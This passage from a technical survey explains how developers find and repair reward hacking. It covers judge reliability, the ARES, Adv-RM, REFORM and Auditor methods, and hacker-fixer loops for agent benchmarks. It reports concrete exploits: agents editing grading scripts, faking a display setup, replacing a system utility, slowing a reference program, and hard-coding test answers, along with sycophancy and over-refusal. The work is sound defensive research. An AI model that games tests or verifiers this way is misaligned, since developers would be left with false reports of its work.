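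The judge also misses four real cases among the 9,706 it didn't flag. Reviewers would have to read just over half of the unflagged cases for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. If they read 300 and found none, about 1 per cent of the unflagged cases, or 97, could still be real. Testing the judge on flaws that people have already confirmed takes less work, though new flaws may be harder for it to detect.

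Real judges can be much worse than this one. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four of them with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4 per cent of the harmful replies, and 83.5 per cent of the replies it flagged were harmful. Gao's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the harmless replies. These false alarms did limited damage because almost half the sample was harmful. With the same error rates on the 10,000 attacks above, the classifier would return about 1,700 cases, of which only 6 per cent would be real.

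*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found many false alarms in actual attack results. People labelled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with it on 1,437 (about 22 per cent). Attacks that sample thousands of replies tend to collect false alarms, so the judge that sorts the attacks should not be the one the attackers trained or searched against.

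If a second judge had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, it would cut the 294 cases to about 96, nearly all of them real. But if it repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, about 191 cases would remain and fewer than half would be real. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so agreement between judges can't replace human review.

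A judge can also miss the flaw the developer is looking for. Gao placed a refusal sentence before harmful replies that the judges had correctly flagged. The three general-purpose language models then changed their verdicts in 39 to 88 per cent of cases, while the dedicated classifier did so in 0.4 per cent. A general-purpose judge might therefore pass many of the replies that exploit a reward's preference for refusals, even if it detects other flaws well. When two human annotators checked 80 replies whose added text had fooled a judge, the refusal sentence also misled one of them in two cases.

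### Grouping exploits by cause

Once people have confirmed the reward flaws, the developer can group the exploits by the repair that would remove them. The four checks below separate the most common causes and work best in the order given, because a score means little if the policy has changed the test that produced it.

| Cause | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can tamper with the test | Run a clean copy of the test. The score falls. | An agent edits the script that grades its work. |
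| The formula combines scores badly | Inspect the components. Each is right, but the total ranks the replies wrongly. | Points for refusing outweigh points for being harmless. |
| A learned model relies on a spurious cue | Change the cue and keep the harm. The score changes. | A refusal sentence makes a guard pass a harmful reply. |
| A rule is missing | Have a person apply the written rules literally. The bad reply still passes. | The rules cover single replies, and the harm is spread over several. |

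*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward, which calls for changing what earns points, from a loosely constrained environment, which calls for fixing bugs or enforcing limits. An exploit may have more than one cause, and the paper notes that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together. For example, if an agent can edit its grading script, the developer can lock the file or penalise the edit. Locking it is usually safer, since a penalty works only if something detects the edit.

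Grouping cases by whether the model meant to cheat is not useful. *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long tasks, describes a supposed C compiler that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, programs handled each feature alone but failed when a test combined several, as one SQL database did. Both programs scored higher than they deserved because the visible tests were incomplete. A developer who collected only the cases that looked like cheating would miss most of the gaps in the tests.

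Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, propose treating each exploit as evidence of what the task left unspecified. They ask which omitted requirement made the exploit the best response to the instructions as written. For AlphaAlign's phrase search, the omitted requirement is that the whole reply must withhold harmful help, whatever its opening words. Writing down the omitted requirement for each exploit is a practical way to group them, because exploits that break the same requirement probably need the same repair.

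Belenky and colleagues also sort exploits into four types by how the score diverges from the goal. In one type, pushing the score past some point makes the real outcome worse, as when a demand for test coverage produces tests that check nothing. In another, an optimiser actively exploits the difference between the two, as when an agent reads the verifier's source code to extract the expected answers. They suggest labelling each exploit with its type and the defect in the verifier, but they haven't yet done so. The defect is probably the more useful label for repair, since it identifies what to change.

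Their explanation works better for missing rules than for spurious cues. WildGuard was already meant to judge whether a reply was harmful, and its reliance on refusal sentences probably came from its training data. Adding another written rule would not change what the network had learned.

### When reviewers disagree

Some cases can't go into the four-cell table because reviewers disagree about whether the conduct was safe. They may be using different criteria. As *CourtGuard* (2026) explains, the criterion in one benchmark is whether a reply is a clear instance of the harmful behaviour, while in another it is whether the reply breaks a set of written rules. Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A reviewer concerned only with usable help would label a reply with unworkable instructions harmless.

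In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three further sources of disagreement. They studied 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people, and fitted a simple model to each person's labels to learn what that person treated as unsafe.

A majority vote hides whether raters disagreed because of a mistake, an unclear rule or different values. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to rate the model's reply. Clearer instructions or better training can correct that mistake. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing. Experts labeled such replies safe, but the rules didn't clearly settle the question and need to be clarified. In other cases, groups of people seemed to hold different values. For example, when a reply suggested tea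 for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, college-educated raters judged it unsafe, while raters with less education accepted it.

Using expert reviewers may not resolve the disagreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who rated mental-health conversations disagreed because they applied different professional frameworks. Averaging their scores would hide those differences.

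Disagreement can also point to a fault in the written rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that forced models to choose between two values, and checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. All five failed the check in 9.7 per cent of cases where the models' answers differed most, compared with 0.7 per cent where they differed least. When such different answers all fail, the rules may allow no acceptable answer. The three models checking the answers often disagreed too; their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But a verdict of "ambiguous" counted as a failure, so unclear rules raised the failure rate partly by definition.

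The developer needs to settle these questions before repairing the reward. Suppose 60 per cent of reviewers prefer a response that flatly refuses over one that changes the subject, and the developer trains a reward model on all their votes. The usual loss is smallest when the refusal scores $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, higher. This gap would change with a different group of reviewers, because it reflects how they split rather than how much worse it is to change the subject.

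If the people responsible for the rules decide that changing the subject is unsafe, reviewers can relabel those replies and sort them like any others. If they decide that both replies are acceptable, the developer can give them equal scores, so that training doesn't favour either one.

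## Retraining a learned reward model on the failures found

Once reviewers have confirmed that a learned reward model scores some harmful replies too high, the most direct repair is to retrain it on corrected rankings. The developer pairs each of these replies with a safe reply to the same prompt, labels the safe one as better, and trains the reward model on the new preference pairs with its usual loss.

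### One pair, worked through

Suppose a harmful reply scores 2.0 and a refusal of the same request scores 1.0. The reward model gives the refusal a probability of $\sigma(1.0-2.0)$, or about 27 per cent, of being the better reply. The loss is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 73 per cent and the loss 0.31.

Training changes the weights in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right ranking. That factor is 0.73 for this pair, but only 0.02 for a pair the model already ranks correctly by 4 points. One exploit therefore changes the weights about 40 times as much as such a pair does, so a small number of exploits can change the model a great deal.

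The push also affects replies outside the pair. The last step in most reward models is a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ lists features the network computes from the text. For example, a model could have a constant of 1.5 and just two features, one for whether the reply is harmful (weight 0.5) and one for whether it refuses (weight −0.5). This model gives the scores above. It also correctly scores answering a harmless request (1.5) higher than refusing it (1.0).

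A training step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta(1-p)(h^+-h^-)$ to the weights, where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the features of the better and worse reply. Here, this step raises the weight on refusing and lowers the weight on harm by the same amount. With $\eta=0.5$, the scores change as follows.

| Reply | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, harmful reply | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.35 |
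| Harmful request, refusal | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.65 |
| Harmless request, answer | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Harmless request, refusal | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.65 |

After two steps, the exploit scores below the refusal, as intended, but the repair has also made refusing a harmless request score above answering it.

A second kind of pair, in which answering a harmless request beats refusing it, prevents this. The model can rank both pairs correctly only if

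$$w_{\text{harm}} < w_{\text{refusal}} < 0,$$

so training has to lower the score for harm and can't simply raise the score for refusing. Real reward models have thousands of features, which leaves many more wrong ways to fit a set of exploits, and ordinary preference data rules out some of them.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) tests a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on BeaverTails, a collection of safety preferences. The model ranked 68.75 per cent of ordinary test pairs correctly. Further training on its failures alone cut this to 51.51 per cent, barely better than guessing, and adding a penalty on changes to the model's internal representation raised it only to 52.32 per cent. Training a new model from scratch on the original data and the failures together gave 67.01 per cent.

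### Repairing the reward model and then the policy

ARES is the most complete example of repairing a safety reward this way. Liang and colleagues start with an attacking model that builds each request from a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. For example, it might write as a forensics expert who wants an example of fabricated evidence for a courtroom demonstration. The attacker also writes a harmful reply and a safe one.

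The policy answers the request, and a judge model scores the answer from 0 (safe) to 5. The reward model scores the attacker's two replies. The scores from both models determine the repair.

| What the policy does | What the reward model does | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Does not write the harmful content | Scores the attacker's harmful reply high | Retrain the reward model |
| Writes harmful content | Scores it low | Train the policy on the prompt |
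| Writes harmful content | Scores it high | Retrain the reward model, then train the policy |

For the first 500 rounds, the attacker picks components at random. After that, each success raises the weights of the components that produced it:

$$w' = \min\!\left(w\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{s_J}{5} + 0.2\min\!\left(\frac{s_R}{40},1\right)\right),\ 0.15\right),$$

where $s_J$ is the judge's score and $s_R$ the reward model's. If a persona has weight 0.05 and helps produce a reply with $s_J=4$ and $s_R=20$, its weight rises by a factor of 1.26 to 0.063. Harmful replies that also earn a high reward raise the weights most, so the search moves towards cases where both models fail. The system also raises the weight of the component's whole category, so that related components get more tries.

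The cap of 0.15 stops any one component from dominating. Liang and colleagues found that, even with the cap, raising the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3 risked narrowing the search to a few components, much as training narrowed Tava's attackers. Still, repairs based on the adaptive search's attacks made 95 per cent of the policy's replies safe on HarmBench, compared with 88 per cent for repairs based on randomly composed attacks.

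The reward model trains first, on the attacks it scored incorrectly, along with HelpSteer2, a general helpfulness dataset, and FalseReject, a dataset meant to prevent over-refusal. The policy then trains with the repaired reward model, on the prompts that made the policy fail and the same two datasets. If the policy trained first, it would learn from a reward model that still gave high scores to some of its harmful replies.

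### What the ARES repair achieved

Liang and colleagues compared ARES with the same two-stage training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a general safety dataset of 10,800 preference pairs. ARES used 4,000 failures it had found itself. All figures are percentages, and the safety figures are the share of replies that a judge model gave the safest score.

| Test | Before safety training | General safety data | ARES |
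|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, StrongREJECT | 79 | 94 | 97 |
| Safe replies, HarmBench | 75 | 88 | 95 |
| Safe replies, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74 | 82 | 96 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 48 | 61 | 56 |
| Mathematics, GSM8K | 80 | 77 | 82 |

The policy in the first column was trained only for helpfulness, which lowered its MMLU score from the released model's 57 per cent to 48 per cent. ARES roughly restored the original score. The released model refused 11 per cent of the harmless XSTest requests, slightly more than the repaired model did.

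Repairing the reward model seems to have helped. When Liang and colleagues kept the original reward model and trained only the policy, on 3,000 ARES attacks, 94 per cent of replies were safe on StrongREJECT and 86 per cent on HarmBench. The full repair used more attacks, but it had already reached 91 per cent on HarmBench with 2,000.

They also scored the reward model directly on RewardBench, a test made of preference pairs. Its accuracy on one set of requests that a model should refuse rose from 78.7 to 94.8 per cent, while its accuracy on chat and reasoning barely changed. On harmless requests with alarming words, where it should score an answer above a refusal, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 93.4 per cent. The repair therefore made the reward model favour refusals slightly too often, even with FalseReject in the training data.

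Without FalseReject the cost was much larger.

| Repair data | Safe replies, StrongREJECT (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 97 | 10 | 56 |
| Without general helpfulness data | 96 | 14 | 51 |
| Without over-refusal data | 99 | 19 | 54 |

The version that refused almost twice as many harmless requests had the best safety score, so a developer who looked only at safety would have chosen it. The judge's instructions also reserve the safest score for a complete refusal, and a vague reply that gives no usable help can score 1, which counts as unsafe. Part of the rise in safety scores may therefore come from more flat refusals. Three human researchers agreed with the judge on all the replies it marked safe and on 96 per cent of those it marked unsafe, but they applied the same rules.

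When Liang and colleagues ran the attacker again after the repair, the share of its attempts that found a failure fell from 63.5 per cent to 4.3 per cent. Most of the remaining failures were ambiguous requests, and they argue that removing these too would make the model refuse too much. The results without FalseReject are consistent with that, since the last two points of safety came with nine more points of over-refusal.

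The second round, though, used the same kind of attacker as the first, with the same four components. It shows that the repair extends to new attacks of that kind, but it couldn't reveal flaws that such attacks never reach. Liang and colleagues designed ARES only for single text requests, not for long conversations, tool use or strings of nonsense characters optimised to break a model. The models were also small, with 1.7 billion parameters in the policy, four billion in the reward model and eight billion in the attacker, so the results may not carry over to a large policy with a stronger reward model.

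### Using a second reward model to find exploits

ARES needs a written list of topics, personas, goals and tactics. Adv-RM, from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), trains an attacker by reinforcement learning without one. Rewarding the attacker only for a high score from the target reward model doesn't work well, because the attacker often learns to write good replies. People judged that only about a fifth of the replies from an attacker trained this way were real exploits.

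Adv-RM therefore brings in a second reward model. As Zhang and colleagues point out in their gibberish study, reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar text. If the target scores a reply high and another model scores it very low, the target may well be wrong. The attacker earns

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T,\\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

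where $r_1$ is the target's score, $r_2$ is the second model's, and $T$ is the target's average score for the starting model's replies to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that missing the threshold always earns less than passing it. Bukharin and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12.

With $\lambda=10$ and $T=0$, nonsense that scores 1 with the target and −3 with the second model earns $1+30=31$. An excellent reply that scores 2 with both earns $2-20=-18$. Once a reply passes the threshold, nearly all the remaining reward comes from lowering the second model's score.

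This worked on three of the highest-ranked public reward models. Human judges confirmed 100 per cent of the attacks on a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83 per cent on a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79 per cent on a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The Skywork model gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the larger Nemotron model to replies without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

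To make repair data, Bukharin and colleagues keep the replies that pass the threshold and produce unusually large disagreement. They pair each one, labeled as the worse reply, with an ordinary reply from the starting model that scores above that model's average. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

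The pairs don't require human labels, so some are wrong. If the rates for the two Nemotron models are typical, people would not call the "worse" reply worse in about one pair in five.

The main benefit was stability. A policy trained on the repaired reward kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward, but its best performance was only slightly better. The repair did not improve the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs, which went from 85.4 to 85.1 per cent. There was little reason to expect an improvement, because the exploits had concerned general quality rather than safety.

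The final policy got worse when the repair data exceeded about 1,000 pairs, probably because the attacks were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. A more varied attacker population might raise that limit. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

Adv-RM finds flaws through disagreement between two reward models, so it misses the flaws they share, including ones that matter for safety. For example, suppose both models learned from data in which every refusal counted as safe, and both give 2 points to an apology followed by harmful instructions. The attacker then earns −18, the same as for an excellent reply, and training steers it away from the flaw.

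### Letting the reward model guide the search

REFORM, the system in Pathmanathan and Huang's study, builds each reply one token at a time and needs no second reward model. To find good replies that score too low, it takes the five most likely next tokens from a policy trained on the preference data and picks among them by lowest score, with some weight on fluency. To find bad replies that score too high, it takes tokens from a policy trained on the same data with the preferences reversed and looks for the highest score.

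The method labels a reply good or bad according to which policy wrote it, and uses the reward model to choose where to look for flaws. This can find flaws that two reward models share. It fails if a policy writes the wrong kind of reply, such as a harmful one from the good policy, so Pathmanathan and Huang had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 check a sample.

In one example, a user asked how to attack a financial institution. The reward model gave −1.21 to a refusal with odd spelling and capitalization, and 2.08 to a reply that described ways to carry out the attack. Training on such scores would teach a policy not to refuse.

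The example also shows a problem with the data, because the reply marked as preferred describes methods of attack too. That reply scored 3.28. REFORM's new pair would teach the reward model to score the refusal above the rejected reply, but not above the preferred one. Ordinary preference data protects against side effects only to the extent that its labels are correct.

Pathmanathan and Huang took the 5 per cent of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they expected to have the most influence, and generated a good and a bad variant of each. This enlarged the dataset by about a tenth. The retrained reward model was, on average, less easily misled by padding, repetition and misspellings, though capitalised harmful words still misled it. Gemini rated policies trained on it as about as safe as those trained on the original reward, or slightly safer.

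REFORM's search found fewer bad replies that score too high than good replies that score too low. Letting it choose from ten or more tokens uncovered more of the high-scoring bad replies but made the text less readable. These replies are the more dangerous failures for a safety reward, so REFORM probably works best alongside an attacker trained to produce them.

### How far the repair spreads

An exploit pair corrects one case for certain, but it may not correct related ones. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. They tested spelling changes, word swaps chosen to raise the score, and unrelated sentences inserted into a reply. Training on several kinds at once gave broader protection, and policies trained on the resulting reward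 models exploited them less.

They used a penalty in place of some preference pairs. If $y'$ is a damaged version of a reply $y$, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\ r(x,y')-r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

which is positive only when the damage raises the score. Nobody has to judge the replies, because inserting a random sentence should never make a reply better. A developer could use the same idea on the flaw that Feng and colleagues found in WildGuard, by adding refusal sentences to harmful replies and penalising any rise in the safety score.

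The size of the benefit also depends on the reward model. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) trained eight reward models on roughly 160 exploit pairs from law and compliance, covering flaws such as citing false authorities or omitting necessary caveats, with three or five ordinary pairs added for each exploit pair. With five, accuracy on each model's weakest categories rose by 2 to 17 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories rose slightly for all eight models, so the ordinary pairs seem to have prevented the kind of damage that Pathmanathan and Huang measured without them.

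The paper's own method edits the reward model's final weights without retraining. It takes the pairs the model ranked wrongly, finds the average change in features from the good reply to the bad one, and removes that direction from the weights. This raised accuracy on the weakest categories by 21 points on average, compared with about 7 for the better of the two retraining mixes.

Editing can cause the same side effect as retraining. In the two-feature model above, the direction from the refusal to the harmful reply is the same as the direction of the weights. Removing it sets both weights to zero, so the model no longer scores answers to harmless requests above refusals. An edit 1.25 times as strong, which the paper used for several models, would make it score refusals higher. In the paper's tests, accuracy on requests that sound unsafe but deserve an answer fell for two of the eight models,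 in one case from 44.6 to 39.1 per cent, and rose for the other six.

### Leaving the reward model alone and gating its score

A developer can also leave the reward model frozen and add a detector that cuts the reward of suspected exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models, a Hacker and an Auditor, against each other. The Hacker writes replies that score high with the reward model while avoiding detection. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal representation of a reply and estimates the probability $A$ that the reply's quality is genuine.

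The Auditor learns genuine quality from replies that people preferred. It learns exploits from Hacker replies that meet two conditions. The reply must outscore the preferred reply, and its internal representation must differ from the rejected reply's in a different direction than the preferred reply's does. The Hacker's older successes stay in the Auditor's training data so that the Auditor doesn't forget them.

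When the real policy trains, it receives

$$R_{\text{gated}} = r(x,y)\,A^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=2$, an exploit that scores 8 and has $A=0.2$ gets $8\times 0.2^2=0.32$. A genuine reply that scores 6 and has $A=0.9$ gets $6\times 0.9^2=4.86$, so the exploit goes from 2 points ahead to 4.54 points behind.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on three exploits: sycophancy (here, abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees), needless length, and programs that game visible tests. None involved a safety reward. They also retrained the reward model on the exploits the Hacker found, so they used the same exploits in two kinds of repair. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B.

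| Reward used in training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness score | Test gaming (%) | Hidden tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Original | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Original, with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
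| Gated by the Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining on the exploits reduced sycophancy about four-fifths as much as gating did, so most of the reduction came from having the exploits. Gating's clearest advantage is that it kept almost all the helpfulness. Adv-RM did worse on both exploits than retraining on the Hacker's discoveries, which Beigi and colleagues attribute to flaws shared by Adv-RM's two reward models.

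They attribute the remaining difference to retraining being a one-time fix, whereas the Auditor acts throughout policy training. This isn't fully convincing, because a retrained reward model also scores every reply, and the Auditor stays frozen while the policy trains. A more likely reason is that the Auditor only has to detect exploits, while a retrained reward model has to combine the quality of a reply and the likelihood of an exploit in a single number. Training it to mark down exploits may also disturb its other rankings.

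The internal representations seem to contain information that is missing from the score. Among 1,000 replies with similarly high scores, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. It misclassified 4 to 9 per cent of each kind, depending on the task. An exploit it misses keeps most of its reward. For example, an exploit that scores 8 and gets $A=0.9$ has a gated reward of 6.48, which is higher than that of the genuine reply above.

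An Auditor may also miss kinds of exploit it wasn't trained on. Auditors trained on sycophancy were fairly good at detecting needless length, and those trained on needless length were fairly good at detecting sycophancy. But Auditors trained on either were only a little better than chance at detecting test gaming, as were Auditors trained on test gaming at detecting the other two. Beigi and colleagues add that the method may not catch failures that come from the preference data itself. The safety guards' bias towards refusal sentences is probably one of these.

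### When the score is negative

Multiplying by a number below 1 brings a score closer to zero, which raises it if it was negative. Suppose an exploit scores −4 with $A=0.2$ and a genuine reply scores −2 with $A=0.9$. Their gated rewards are

$$-4\times 0.2^2=-0.16 \quad\text{and}\quad -2\times 0.9^2=-1.62.$$

The gate ranks the exploit above the genuine reply, reversing the reward model's original order. The higher the detector's confidence that a reply is an exploit, the more the gate raises its score.

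Negative scores are common. The loss for preference pairs depends only on differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from every score leaves it unchanged, and the zero point is arbitrary. Beigi and colleagues give no rule for negative scores. The high-reward replies in their analysis average about 0.9, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1 with no negative scores, but they don't state the scale.

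The simplest remedy is to choose a floor $m$ below every score and apply the gate to the score's distance above it, giving $(r-m)A^{\gamma}$. With $m=-10$, the exploit gets $6\times 0.04=0.24$ and the genuine reply gets $8\times 0.81=6.48$, so the genuine reply correctly ranks higher. The floor must stay below the score of anything the policy later writes, including gibberish.

Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem. *IR$^3$* (2026) splits an estimated reward into a clean part and a hacking part, and one of its proposed repairs subtracts the hacking part from the clean part. A similar penalty of $5(1-A)$ would change the scores of −4 and −2 to −8 and −2.5. But a fixed penalty has a maximum, and a policy can still gain from any exploit that outscores an honest reply by more than that maximum. The constrained version of *IR$^3$* increases the penalty whenever the hacking part exceeds a set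 limit.

### Choosing between the repairs

Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, don't require any known exploits. Suppose an exploit scores 8 with one model and 2 with each of two others, while an honest reply scores 6 with all three. The exploit averages 4, so it ranks below the honest reply. If all three models share the flaw and give the exploit 8, it averages 8 and ranks above the honest reply. Some ensembles also subtract the standard deviation of the scores. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models correlated strongly with quality on their attacker's replies (−0.70) but hardly at all on ordinary ones (−0.05), so this penalty mostly adds noise until the policy starts writing unusual text.

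| | Data needed | Main side effects | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Correctly labelled exploit pairs, ordinary pairs, and harmless requests that deserve an answer | More refusals; changes to unrelated scores | Exploits unlike those in the pairs |
| Gating | Many exploits and genuine replies, plus access to the reward model's internals | Genuine replies lose about a fifth of their reward; negative scores can change order | Exploits the detector misses; good replies that score too low |
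| Ensemble | Several reward models, preferably trained on different data | Higher cost of scoring; less helpful policies in Beigi and colleagues' tests | Flaws that the models share |

Because $A$ is never above 1, a gate can only reduce a positive score. It can't raise the score of a persuasive reply that the reward model undervalues for not containing a refusal. Retraining can correct scores that are too low as well as too high, so it is the better first choice for a safety reward that wrongly favours refusals. A gate is more useful when a known exploit keeps returning after retraining, or when the ordinary preference data is no longer available to mix into the retraining data.

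A developer who uses both retraining and an Auditor should retrain the reward model before training the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal representations, and retraining changes them, so an Auditor trained on the old version may no longer detect the exploits it once caught.

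## Rewriting rules, tests and scoring formulas

Many rewards contain no learned model. They are rules, tests or formulas written by people or programs, so a developer can repair one by editing it instead of retraining a model. The developer can read the change before applying it and undo it if it goes wrong. But an edit can still do damage, usually by rejecting good conduct along with the exploit.

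### What makes an edit targeted

A targeted edit removes the cause of the exploit, still accepts every legitimate solution, and changes as little else as possible.

One benchmark task requires an AI agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The verifier uses a system utility to check which resolutions are available. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents passed without setting up the display by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display, or replacing the utility with a script that printed the expected text.

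Checking that the utility is genuine would block only the last of these. All three work because the verifier trusts evidence the agent can fake. A better edit would have a clean copy of a browser take a screenshot at each resolution. Banning new packages would be too broad, because an honest agent has to install a display driver. Small edits are also safer because each extra restriction may reject a solution the developer hasn't thought of.

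### An audit of 1,968 tasks

Zhong and colleagues first measured how common such exploits are. They gave 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and told the models to pass each task without solving it. The models couldn't see the verifiers' source code. 4,848 attempts passed, and a judge model classed 75 per cent of these as exploits and the rest as honest solutions. At least one exploit was found for 323 tasks (16 per cent). The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms. The true share is probably higher, since a stronger attacker might succeed on more tasks.

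Many tasks had several unrelated exploits, so one repair often wouldn't be enough. But a repair to one verifier could help others, because the same kinds of exploit recurred across tasks.

### The hacker-fixer loop

To automate the repairs, Zhong and colleagues use three models. The hacker is an attacker that tries to earn full reward without doing the task, the fixer edits the verifier, and the solver attempts the task honestly. Each round has three steps:

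1. The hacker gets up to three tries, and sees a summary of its failures before trying again. If all three fail, the loop stops.
2. The fixer reads the successful exploit and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. It can also decide that the hacker's solution was legitimate and leave the verifier alone.
3. The solver attempts the task once with the edited verifier. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

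The loop runs for up to ten rounds, not counting those that only copy repairs from other tasks. It excludes tasks that the solver can't pass in four attempts with the original verifier.

Two additions help the hacker and fixer find and repair more flaws. The first lets the hacker read the verifier's source code, which the agents it represents can't do. In KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU code, the reward is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the agent's program. On one task, a hacker that could read the code slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers without access didn't find this exploit in 49 attempts. The hacker loses access after the eighth round, so that the last rounds match the conditions a real agent would face.

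The second addition is a shared pool of repairs. When a fixer improves code that many tasks use, it puts the change in the pool, and fixers working on other tasks can copy it.

### Results on KernelBench

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 100 KernelBench tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. They then tested the repaired verifier on one task against two stronger models. Each model carried out 15 known exploits collected from public reports and also attempted fresh attacks without hints. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

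| Version of the loop | Known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fresh attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fresh attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 62 | 76 | 61 |
| Hacker without source code, no pool | 52 | 20 | 61 |
| Hacker without source code, pool | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Hacker with source code, no pool | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hacker with source code, pool | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The basic loop stopped after two rounds because its hacker found no more exploits, but Claude's attacks still succeeded as often as before. Either addition alone removed most of the remaining exploits. With both additions, the final verifier for the test task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the test task itself.

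### A repair that blocked honest solutions

To save money on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver model with a stored reference solution. This solution never used PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, although the task instructions showed agents how to use it. While blocking exploits, the fixer also disabled something the function needed. The reference solution still passed, so the loop kept the edit.

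The loop's final verifier blocked every attack in the test, but it also rejected every honest solution by Gemini and Claude. An attack success rate of zero doesn't by itself show that a verifier works, because a verifier that rejects everything would also score zero.

In one round, a fixer happened to test its edit on a solution that used the blocked function, saw the solution fail and narrowed the edit. The verifier then accepted 94 per cent of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22 per cent of Claude's, because a second restriction interfered with the way Claude usually wrote GPU code. The broad edit was copied back from the pool in later rounds, which undid the correction and showed that a shared pool can spread bad repairs as well as good ones.

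Zhong and colleagues finally showed the fixer an honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest edit that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed both restrictions. The verifier then accepted 98 per cent of Gemini's honest solutions and 92 per cent of Claude's, and still blocked every attack. The results in the table include this extra step.

Relaxing an edit can also expose flaws it was hiding. When the researchers made the same change to the verifier from the fifth round, Gemini's success rate rose from 5 to 41 per cent on known exploits and from 0 to 61 per cent on fresh attacks. By the eighth round, other repairs had fixed those flaws. A developer who loosens a restriction should therefore rerun all the old attacks.

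### Why Terminal Bench improved less

Terminal Bench tests agents on varied command-line work. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 77 of its tasks, this time with a solver model. The success rate of known exploits fell from 50 to 39 per cent, and that of new attacks from 39 to 17 per cent.

All KernelBench tasks use the same verifier, so repairs from many tasks went into one program. Terminal Bench tasks each have their own tests, so the pool could share only the code around those tests.

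The known exploits were also harder to block. People had devised all eight, and each tampered with programs that the tests depend on. If a replaced program reports success before the tests start, better tests can't help. The loop repairs only what its hacker, a model, finds, which may be why it did better against fresh attacks by another model.

Editing the verifier can't repair every task. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. From inside the agent's isolated environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the developers would have to redesign the environment.

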